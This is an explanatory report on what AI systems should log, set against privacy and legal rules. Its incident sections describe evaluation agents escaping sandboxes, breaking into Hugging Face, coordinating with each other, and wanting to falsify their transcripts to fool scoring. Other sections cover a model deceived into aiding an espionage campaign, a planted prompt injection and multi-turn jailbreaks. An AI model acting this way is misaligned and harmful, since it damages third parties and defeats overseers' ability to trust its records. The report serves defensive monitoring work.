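# Security problems created by logging and monitoring AI systems

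## What AI systems record, and why they must

Operators of AI systems routinely log what goes into and comes out of them, and people or other programs monitor the logs for faults, misuse and attacks. Operators of ordinary computer systems have done this for decades, and governments now expect it of those who run AI. Logging and monitoring also create security problems. The logs hold whatever people typed, which makes them worth stealing, and operators often cannot tell from the statistics they watch whether a change comes from an attacker or from customers who have started to behave differently.

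A *log* is the stored, time-ordered record of events in a system, and a *log entry* is one item in it. The draft international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the parts an entry can have: a timestamp, an identifier for the component or user that produced it, a code for the type of event, a severity level, and a payload, which is the content itself. A companion draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. A fraud model that raises no alert for a whole day may therefore have produced an event worth recording.

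*Monitoring* means examining live events or log entries to find faults, misuse or attacks. ISO/IEC counts both human operators and automated tools as monitors. It lists cyberattacks alongside malfunction, abnormal usage and use outside the intended domain, so the same monitors may be looking for all of these at once.

Logs vary in how much they record. A *transcript* is the full text of a session with an AI system: the user's prompts, the documents the system retrieved, its calls to other software and its replies. *Metadata* are facts about a request other than its content, such as the time, account, model version and length. Transcripts grow long when the system is an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a web browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands).

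*Drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between that data and the right answer. For example, the data changes when cardholders spend more in December. If thieves switch from large purchases to small ones, the relation changes too, because a small purchase no longer suggests an honest customer.

### Two sample entries

The table shows two invented log entries, one from a bank's fraud classifier (a model that scores card payments) and one from a hospital's chat agent.

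| Part of the entry | Fraud classifier | Hospital chat agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2 March 2026, 09:14:07 | 2 March 2026, 09:14:31 |
| Source | Payment scorer, model version 4.2 | Ward assistant, model version 11, a nurse's account |
| Event type | Score computed | Task completed |
| Severity | Warning | Information |
| Input | Amount 412.50 euros; merchant type "electronics"; 38 minutes and 1,140 km since the last payment; account age 2,310 days | Prompt: "Can Mrs Lind in bed 12 have ibuprofen for her knee? Her daughter says she reacted badly to something last year." |
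| Retrieved material | None | Patient note: "Karin Lind, born 1951. Warfarin 3 mg daily. Overdose in 2024, family not informed." |
| Tool call | None | Interaction check, ibuprofen with warfarin |
| Output | Score 0.87, payment held for review | Reply: "Avoid ibuprofen. With warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding. Ask the doctor about an alternative." |

An ordinary web server's log stops at roughly the fourth row. It gives the time, a network address, the page requested, a status code and the number of bytes. The fraud classifier adds a few values whose ranges engineers know in advance. For example, the distance between two payments can't exceed about 20,000 km, and an account's age can't be negative. If the bank decides that the merchant type reveals too much about its customers, it can drop that field from every entry with one software change.

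The hospital has no such field to drop. The nurse asked about a painkiller, and the entry now holds a patient's name, bed and medication, along with an overdose that her family does not know about. The agent fetched the most sensitive part, which the nurse never typed. Nobody can predict what the next prompt or note will contain, so the hospital has to guard every entry as closely as the most sensitive one. The usefulness of an entry is also hard to predict. ISO/IEC concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

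Free text may also carry the attack. Suppose the patient's file contains a letter from an outside clinic, and someone has added a sentence to it telling the assistant to send the whole ward's records to an external address. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Web servers face a similar problem when a visitor types database commands into a form, but those commands have a syntax that a filter can search for, whereas the sentence in the letter is plain English like the text around it. An investigator with only the metadata would see a session of normal length with one more tool call than usual, and would need the retrieved letter to learn why. The stored letter also remains a hazard, because any language model that later checks the log for attacks will read the same sentence.

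What counts as normal for an AI system changes over time. A fraud score of 0.87 doesn't have a fixed meaning in the way a web server's "internal error" code does, because the spread of scores shifts with holidays, new kinds of shop and each new model version. Monitors therefore compare current data with a *baseline*, a set of reference data from an earlier period. If the operator never updates the baseline, harmless use gradually begins to look abnormal, but frequent updates can let a slow enough attacker's activity become part of the baseline. ISO/IEC lists adversarial attack, out-of-domain input and model drift as separate events that should trigger a log entry, though the same shift in the data can fit all three.

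### What European law requires

The European Union will soon make some of this recording compulsory. The heaviest duties in its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes two groups of these systems. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, biometrics and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a medical device, toy or lift. The Act's logging rule would apply to the hospital agent in the table if it counted as a medical device, but probably not if it only helped staff find the visiting hours.

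The logging rule is Article 12, which has three paragraphs. Paragraph 1, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Whoever builds the system must therefore design it to be able to keep a log without a person writing the entries, and that ability must last beyond testing and the first months of use.

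Paragraph 2 requires the log to be able to capture three kinds of event, to give a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Point (a) concerns events that help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1) or has been substantially modified. CEN explains such a risk as a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended purpose. A substantial modification is a change after the sale that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. Point (b) concerns post-market monitoring under Article 72, in which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) follows how it performs in use. Point (c) concerns monitoring under Article 26(5) by the deployer, the organisation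 that uses the system, such as a bank or a hospital.

None of these points mentions attackers, so an attack belongs in an Article 12 log only if it may make the system dangerous, changes how it performs, or disturbs the operation that the deployer has to monitor. Paragraph 2 also doesn't mention prompts, replies or any other particular content. Providers could therefore disagree about whether traceability requires the full transcript or only model versions, error codes and tool calls.

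Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only in paragraph 3, and only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by comparing them, typically by face, with a database. These logs must show at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5). A camera in a station may scan thousands of faces in an hour, but the log must include input data only for those that produced a match. The legislators therefore did not require a recording of everything, even for one of the most intrusive uses in the Act. Article 12 does not specify how long the entries must be kept or who may read them; other articles and data-protection law deal with that.

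In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council amended the Act to postpone the dates from which Article 12 applies, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). Article 12 is in Section 2 of Chapter III, and according to The Legal 500, Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the original deadlines as August 2026 and August 2027 and notes that the core requirements have not changed.

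Under a transitional rule, high-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities face a stricter rule, but a credit-scoring model that a lender buys in November 2027 could run for years without an Article 12 log. Late standards were one reason for the delay, but according to The Legal 500, the legislators set fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of any standard.

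### What security agencies advise

For systems outside the high-risk class, and for those outside Europe, the main official text is advisory. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development* in 2023, together with partner bodies in countries including Australia and Nigeria. The guidelines are mainly for providers, including companies that build on a model hosted by someone else. They cover all kinds of machine learning, so they apply to both the fraud classifier and the hospital agent.

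Two short passages near the end deal directly with logging. The one on behaviour asks providers to measure their system's outputs and performance so that they can observe "sudden and gradual changes in behaviour affecting security". Providers should be able to identify possible intrusions and compromises "as well as natural data drift". The agencies thus expect providers to account for both attacks and innocent changes with the same measurements, but they give no test for telling the two apart and no acceptable rate of false alarms.

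In the other passage, the agencies ask providers to monitor and log inputs, such as inference requests, queries and prompts, for compliance, audit, investigation, and repair after a compromise or misuse. Providers may also look explicitly for adversarial inputs and for inputs unlike the model's training data. Asking for the prompts themselves goes further than Article 12 does. The agencies say the logging must be in line with privacy and data-protection requirements, but they leave providers to work out what they can still log.

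Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies treat logs as a target. They say providers should recognise where access to their assets "enables an attacker", and they list logs among those assets, alongside models, prompts and user feedback. Providers should treat logs as sensitive data and protect their confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker would violate confidentiality by copying the hospital's entries, integrity by editing them, and availability by deleting them. Providers should also tell users where their data may be stored and whether employees or partners may review it. Customers should get good audit logs at no extra charge so that they can respond to incidents. This gives more organisations copies of the records, and each must protect its own.

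### The two draft standards

The guidelines and Article 12 are short, but two draft standards from 2025 and 2026, one by ISO/IEC and one by CEN, give the detail an engineer would need. ISO/IEC's draft of 24970 requires organisations to consider risk when they choose which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which of the relevant ones to log. They may vary how often they record, for example by recording more often during a cyberattack. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for choosing events, as well as any limits that come from privacy or from memory and storage. It must also state what happens when the log runs out of room, which matters for security because an attacker could fill the log by flooding the system with requests.

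Logs "can" include inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and screenshots, but the draft does not require full transcripts. Organisations can limit the content or the storage time to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, describes the clause on required information as mostly about errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers, and user identifiers where privacy permits. On that description, the bank's entry would fit easily. The hospital's entry would also fit, and its supplier could leave out the prompt and the patient note if it could justify the omission.

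CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, ties the recording to Article 12 and comes closer to a test of how much is enough. It interprets traceability under the article as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector can check the fraud classifier by rerunning the calculation with the feature values and model version to see whether it yields 0.87. A hospital agent that reads free text and chooses its own tool calls is harder to check, and an inspector would need at least some of what it read to tell whether it stayed within its purpose. Traceability and privacy are likely to conflict over how much of the transcript a "sufficient account" requires. The draft also requires continual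 reassessment of which events to log, which suits systems whose normal behaviour keeps changing.

Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor prEN 18229-1 was final in 2026. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that 24970 was a final draft and that 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on a proposal. He writes that ISO/IEC supplies the technical specification, and CEN builds on it and maps the result to the Act. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, also lists 24970 as a final draft. In September, a European catalogue of standards still listed both as drafts, under the entries *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (CEN/CENELEC).

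A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to conform with the Act only after the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. The first standard cited was EN 18286, which concerns quality management under Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. No logging standard had been cited by then. CEN's logging standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, and the European edition of ISO/IEC's on 14 June 2027. Those dates would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months before Article 12 applies to them, and less if either text is late.

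### Three views of what to record

The law requires traceability without specifying what content to log, the agencies ask for prompts within the limits of privacy, and the draft standards call for reasons. Operators can meet much of this with very different logs, and there are three broad views on which to choose. The first is to record every prompt, document, tool call and reply, because nobody knows beforehand which of them an investigation will need. The second is to record as little as possible, because data that was never stored cannot be stolen. The third is to have software analyse the full content without anyone reading it, so that staff see totals and alerts instead of transcripts.

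Much of the disagreement is about facts. It concerns how often stored prompts leak, and whether redaction (removing personal data and secrets from a text before storing or sharing it) makes a leak harmless. It also concerns whether anyone can tell an attack from drift, with or without the full text, whether the log can be trusted once an intruder or the monitored agent can write to it, and how long an entry stays useful compared with how long it stays dangerous.

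## The case for recording everything

The people who want operators to keep full transcripts are mostly those who have to explain events afterward: incident investigators, abuse teams at AI providers, and accountability researchers. They argue that metadata can show that something happened, but only the text shows what happened and why. A break-in in July 2026 is a good test of that claim because two companies and a team of outside investigators reconstructed it from different records.

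### Reconstructing an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation named ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents they were.

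Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They established the order of events, found which credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They say this took hours instead of the usual days. The log held the intruder's actual commands, not just metadata. A later timeline from the company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs in a sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs.

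Even with all this, Hugging Face could say what the intruder had done but not which model was behind it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this as the victim's view.

OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face from the contents of some files. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alert on 19 July about unusual calls to its internal systems. The alert was based on metadata, and nothing in it indicated a link to Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own break-in. A list of file names, sizes and dates would not have revealed this match. Metadata might still have revealed the link, since one of OpenAI's hostnames also turned up in Hugging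 Face's investigation.

The agents' reasons were harder to establish. OpenAI let in three outside investigators. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on an improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

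The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the program that scored their test worked than in stealing the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. At least a fifth of them also showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scoring program and weren't thinking about human readers.

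With metadata alone, the investigators could have counted many of the agents, seen the traffic rise on 11 July and listed the systems the agents reached. They could not have told whether an agent was stealing answers, obeying another agent or mistaking Hugging Face for part of the test, and each of these needs a different fix. They would also have missed a mistaken belief that drove much of the activity. The agents thought the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had got their answers. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so there were no system events from it to log, and the investigators learned of the belief only because the agents wrote about it.

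Access to full transcripts didn't settle what motivated the agents. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues, who also had access to transcripts, give more weight to their curiosity about the scoring.

The investigators also benefited from records that nobody had at first recognised as valuable. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for known signs of the intrusion. It later searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board and found 1,196, including some from the first set. Wijk and colleagues say the extra transcripts substantially deepened their understanding. If OpenAI had stored only the runs that matched its first list of warning signs, most of the agents that used the board would have been missing from the records.

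OpenAI then went back further and reviewed the reasoning in millions of past runs from the training of its models. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one training run. Its monitoring had until then concentrated on internal coding work, so it was using old records to answer a new question. METR wants outside investigators to be able to do the same. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR says they should examine how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This is the best argument for keeping everything, because an operator can't know which fields it will need for a question it hasn't thought of yet.

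One limit on what other operators can learn from the case is that the investigators also lacked some simple metadata. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them, and checked their method against exact times for only 20 actions. Omitting timestamps from full transcripts saves very little space and makes the order of events much harder to establish.

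These were also records of machines taking a test. No customer had typed anything into them, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, so keeping them posed little privacy risk. A hospital that kept every nurse's questions for the same reason would expose its patients to a risk that nobody faced at OpenAI.

### Attacks spread over many requests

Abuse teams also want the history, because an attacker can split a job into requests that look harmless individually. A filter that checks each request separately would then let them all through.

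Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that began with suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group convinced Claude that it was a security company carrying out defensive tests. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work on its own in an operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

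The cover story is plausible for any single request, since real security companies ask for the same kind of help. It is much less plausible when one customer claims to be testing government agencies and chemical manufacturers in several countries at once. To notice this, a provider has to know which organisations the requests concern. Their names appear in the prompts and tool calls, while metadata would show only heavy use. The provider could, however, extract the names as the requests arrive and keep only that list, which would take up far less space than the transcripts and reveal less about the customer.

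Mass copying of a model's outputs depends even more on volume. In *distillation*, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is common and legitimate when a company does it with its own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These too are the company's own figures, about its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as an allegation.

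The exchanges average roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach without doing anything wrong. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges*, a secondary source, adds that the fraudulent accounts mixed copying with legitimate requests. It attributes just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek therefore accounted for about 1% of the total, and a provider that looked only for very high volumes could have missed it.

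Much of the evidence that tied the accounts together was metadata. VPNCentral mentions network addresses, payment patterns and other metadata, none of which requires anyone to store a prompt. Content helps to show what the accounts wanted. The same summary lists reasoning for DeepSeek, and tool use and computer vision for Moonshot, and a provider can't read those interests from a payment record. It also needs some content to avoid banning a group of honest customers who share an office network and a company card. But once the metadata has picked out a suspicious group, the provider can start storing its prompts from that day on. Stored transcripts from before that day matter most if the campaign has already ended, or if the provider wants to know how much the copiers obtained. (Experiments on recognising repeated, similar queries come later, with the other ways to tell an attack from drift.)

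An attack can also build up within one conversation. In an invented three-turn example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the user proposes a creative-writing game, then asks how a thief in the story would reason about a break-in, and finally asks for a working script based on that reasoning. Each turn follows naturally from the one before, and the last looks much worse to a reader who knows how the conversation began.

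One proposed remedy is to score the safety of every turn and watch the trend. Software would have to read each turn as it arrives, but the operator could then keep the scores and discard the text. The proposal also calls for tracking which earlier turns remain in the model's *context*, the text it uses when it answers. Agents often summarise old turns to save space, and an attacker may plant an instruction early so that it survives in the summary. A falling score would then reveal a problem, but an investigator would need the text of the earlier turns to find its source.

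### Accountability and human oversight

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators of software built on large language models (LLMs) should expect security failures as a normal part of operation, because better models and filters won't prevent them all. The paper calls for an equivalent of endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously watches an organisation's computers and steps in when one shows signs of an attack. For LLM applications, the logs would cover every stage from the user's prompt through retrieval and tool calls to the final reply.

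Ordinary software logs fall short for LLMs for two reasons. First, a conventional program usually fails with explicit symptoms, such as an error code, while an LLM may complete its task without any error even after a prompt injection. Second, LLMs are non-deterministic, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A hospital that reruns a nurse's question may get a different answer, and if it did not store the original reply, it may have no way to prove what the assistant told her.

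The paper sorts the dangers into 14 categories and lists what to record for each. The lists help test the case for recording everything, because they include much more than transcripts and some of the items don't require the text. The right-hand column of the table classifies a selection of the items by kind of record.

| Threat | What Zhang and colleagues would record | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
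| Prompt injection | Prompts, retrieved passages and tool outputs, with the source of each document | Mostly content |
| Adversarial inputs (text written to slip past filters) | Counts of invisible characters, and how far a request lies from ordinary ones | Numbers that software computes from content |
| Gradual steering over several turns | Safety score per turn, changes to stored memory, earlier turns still in context | Computed numbers and some content |
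| Overloading the service | Request sizes, error codes, tool calls per prompt, cost per user | Metadata |
| Manipulated user ratings | Timing, origin and rate of the ratings | Metadata |
| Tampering with the deployed model | Who submitted an update, its digital signature, changes to settings | Metadata |

Prompt injection is the clearest reason to keep text. A hash of each retrieved document (a short code, computed from the text, that changes if the text does) can show that someone altered the clinic's letter, but not what sentence they added. If the clinic has since restored the original, the hospital's stored copy may be the only remaining record of that sentence.

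The prompts add little to the detection of overloading or tampering with the model, so an operator worried mainly about those attacks could follow the paper's advice without keeping any conversations. Because it is a position paper with constructed examples, it gives reasons for what to watch but doesn't show how many attacks an operator would catch that way.

Another paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that even complete transcripts leave out important information about high-risk systems that work with staff or under their supervision. It argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many serious failures come from confusion about who is in charge, what someone has delegated to the machine, or whether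 anyone really exercised oversight.

To remedy this, the paper proposes a minimum set of additional log entries. They would record when authority passes between a person and the system, whether the system acts in the role its provider declared, and when a person should check the work. They would also record attempts to correct a mistake, signs of what an answer was based on, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper tries out these entries on an invented hiring process and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares.

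The hospital's log entry has this gap. It ends with the assistant's advice to ask the doctor about an alternative painkiller, and doesn't record whether the nurse asked, what the doctor decided, or whether either of them noticed that the advice depended on an old note. If the patient came to harm, the hospital couldn't answer its main question even with a perfect transcript of the chat.

Most of the missing facts are metadata. The bank, for example, could log who released a held payment, when that person opened the case and when they approved it. An approval four seconds after opening would suggest that nobody had reviewed the case, and the log could show this without containing the customer's purchases. Judging what an answer was based on does require content, because someone has to compare the answer with its source. The paper therefore supports richer logs, but it gives only limited support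 to the view that keeping all the text makes a log complete.

### Cost, exposure and time

Analysing logs costs far more than storing them. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, or roughly $300 per transcript. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators read only a small part themselves and gave the rest to AI agents, whose judgment they describe as often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators also worried that the model doing the analysis, one of the two involved in the attack, judged the agents under review too charitably. A nurse's chat is far shorter, but a hospital has many of them and doesn't have a budget of this size to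 review them.

Records don't help if nobody acts on them in time. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It has since expanded its use of software that examines agents' reasoning and actions. By the company's own estimate, the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, prompt analysis of the content would have provided the protection, and storing it afterwards would have helped only the investigation.

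If full records leak, they can also harm people and companies that had no say in making them. The files that OpenAI preserved contained Hugging Face's credentials, so anyone who stole the files could have tried to use the credentials before Hugging Face replaced them. Hugging Face had a similar problem with its own log. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, and noted that this also kept credentials from leaving its systems. A smaller company without that equipment would have to choose between sending its secrets to a supplier and leaving much of the log unread. Zhang and colleagues add that when a system adjusts itself according to its own records, an attacker can steer it by feeding in false reports.

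The three arguments also support keeping records for different periods. A few weeks of full records would have covered the Hugging Face break-in itself, which began on 11 July and which OpenAI linked to its agents within nine days. But OpenAI dates the first file that an agent improperly left on OpenAI's internal package server to 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July, and the first message asking other agents for help to 12 May. If OpenAI had deleted everything after 30 days, it would have kept the records of the attack but lost those of the first signs of the behaviour that led to it. It could have kept records of its test and training runs for much longer than its customers' conversations, because the test runs contain far less private information.

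A conversation like the three-turn example may last minutes, so an operator can score it and delete most of the text soon afterwards. Campaigns that use thousands of accounts may run for longer. A provider needs to keep account and payment metadata for at least that long to connect the accounts, along with the text of those it already suspects. Accountability can require the longest retention, because a rejected job applicant may complain months after the decision. The employer can answer the complaint with the material behind that decision and the name of the person who made it, without keeping every other conversation its staff had with the system.

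## The case for recording as little as possible

An employer that keeps the material behind one rejected application must still decide what to do with thousands of conversations that nobody has complained about. Minimisers, who want operators to record as little as possible, would not have stored the text of those conversations. Thieves cannot steal text that does not exist, staff cannot misuse it, and courts cannot demand it.

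Suppose the hospital's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day. An intruder who copies the log once gets 60,000 conversations if the hospital keeps them for 30 days, and 730,000 if it keeps them for a year. If the hospital stores none, the intruder gets only the conversations nurses have while the intruder is inside the system.

An operator that stores text must also protect it from its own employees. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how the company does this for conversations it keeps for safety checks. By default, no employee can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when software has flagged it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a second log that they cannot alter. These controls have to work for as long as the text is kept, and an operator that stored nothing would not need them.

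Many businesses find it hard to let a supplier keep their text even when they trust its security. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports the objections customers raised when the company consulted more than 100 of them about its retention rules. When a firm lets another company hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some firms must also follow strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so they want any human reviewer to be one of their own staff.

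### Zero data retention

The most common way to apply this view is *zero data retention* (ZDR), a contract term or setting under which a provider agrees not to store prompts and replies after answering. Without ZDR, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and replies, for up to 30 days, or longer if necessary to comply with the law or prevent harm. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar ZDR arrangement. Both companies offer ZDR mainly for their APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's own software calls a model. The table gives the main terms as of November 2026.

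| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Organisations that ask the sales team, each enabled separately | Organisations that OpenAI has approved and that accept extra requirements |
| Flagged content | Prompts and replies, for up to two years | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |
| Features outside ZDR | Batch jobs (29 days), code execution (up to 30 days), uploaded files (until deleted or expired) | Batch jobs, uploaded files and stored conversations (until deleted) |
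| Models outside ZDR | The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families (30 days), unless Anthropic authorises an exception | Any model that OpenAI withdraws from ZDR for a particular customer, with written notice |

Consumers cannot get zero data retention (ZDR) from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic excludes its Free, Pro and Max plans, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans. A hospital's ZDR contract therefore doesn't cover a patient's note that a nurse pastes into a personal account.

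A customer with ZDR could easily use an exempt feature without realizing that its data will be stored. A programmer at the hospital might send a month's discharge letters to Claude overnight as a batch job, because batches suit large, slow tasks. Anthropic would then store the letters for 29 days. No error message would warn the programmer, because Anthropic treats using such a feature as choosing to step outside the ZDR arrangement.

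Anthropic recommends a different arrangement, named after the US health-privacy law HIPAA, for organisations that handle American patients' data. Under this arrangement, the API rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature, but Anthropic may keep data as long as it applies encryption, access controls and audit logging. An American hospital that followed this advice would be relying on Anthropic to protect stored data rather than to store none.

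The exemption for flagged content depends on a classifier's output, which may not match what the customer did. A bank's security team that asks Claude to help attack the bank's own network could trigger a flag, and Anthropic could then keep the session for up to two years. Even when nothing is flagged, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results. These are labels rather than conversations, but a label marking a session as a possible cyberattack still reveals something about the customer.

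Other data can remain after the model answers. OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on the machine that processed it, for up to 24 hours, to handle similar prompts faster. If the model calls an outside tool, the company that runs the tool applies its own retention rules to whatever it receives. ZDR covers only the provider's copy, so the hospital may still have a full transcript on its own servers.

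The exemption for whole models dates from 9 June 2026, when Anthropic began to require that data from its most capable models be kept for 30 days, because it considers those models more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, the two newest added on 9 November. In August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies.

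The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI was weaker by November. Anthropic had offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on the Fable models for a limited time, while it built a system that would store the records in the customer's own cloud account. OpenAI's terms allowed it to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models. It would then usually keep the content encrypted and closed to human reviewers unless the law required otherwise, but its staff could read content that classifiers had flagged if this was needed to investigate or prevent severe risks.

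A customer can read these terms but can't look inside the provider's servers to see whether it keeps them. (An experiment that used canaries, unique fake secrets whose later use reveals who saw them, to test zero-retention settings comes later, with the other evidence on leaks.)

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has tried to design AI servers that don't keep users' data, and to let outsiders check that they don't. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts a request so that only certain servers can read it. One of those servers decrypts the request, computes the answer, returns it and discards the user's data.

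Much of the design removes tools that administrators normally rely on. Apple's staff cannot open a remote shell on one of these servers, even during a fault. Apple also left out general-purpose logging, which lets any program write any text to a log. On an ordinary server, a programmer hunting for a bug may add a line of code that records each failed request, and users' prompts then accumulate in the log although nobody decided to store them. On Apple's servers, only log fields and measurements that the company has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. An entry could contain an error code and a duration, for example, but it would have no field that could hold a prompt.

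Outsiders can check a good deal of this. Apple publishes the software its servers run and enters a cryptographic fingerprint of each version in a public list, from which it cannot remove anything unnoticed. Before sending a request, a device requires the server to prove that it is running a version on the list. Researchers can run the same software on a Mac. Apple has also released the source code of some components, including the one that filters outgoing log entries, and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws.

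Apple has not released all of the source code, and a server's proof depends on hardware that Apple designed. Still, researchers who doubt the logging rules can examine the program that enforces them, and ZDR customers cannot. Few operators could copy the design, because Apple controls the device, the server and the operating system on both, whereas a hospital usually buys its model from one company and its computers from others.

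Fixed fields also make it harder to learn from surprises. An operator that discovers a gap has to specify a new field, review it and release new software, and the field will be empty for all earlier events. This would rarely trouble the bank, but it is a bigger problem for the hospital, whose agent reads free text.

### Leaving content out by default

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, takes a milder approach. Programmers use its libraries to send measurements and log entries from their software to any monitoring tool they choose, and its conventions give the fields common names so that different tools can read them. The conventions for generative AI include fields for the model's name, the number of input and output tokens, and the type of any error.

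The 2025 revision of these conventions, version 1.37, advises libraries not to capture instructions, prompts and replies by default, but to let the operator turn capture on. The operator can then put the text in the same record as the other fields, or store it elsewhere and log only a reference to it. Storing it separately allows the hospital to give engineers the metadata and restrict the text to a few investigators, or to delete the text sooner.

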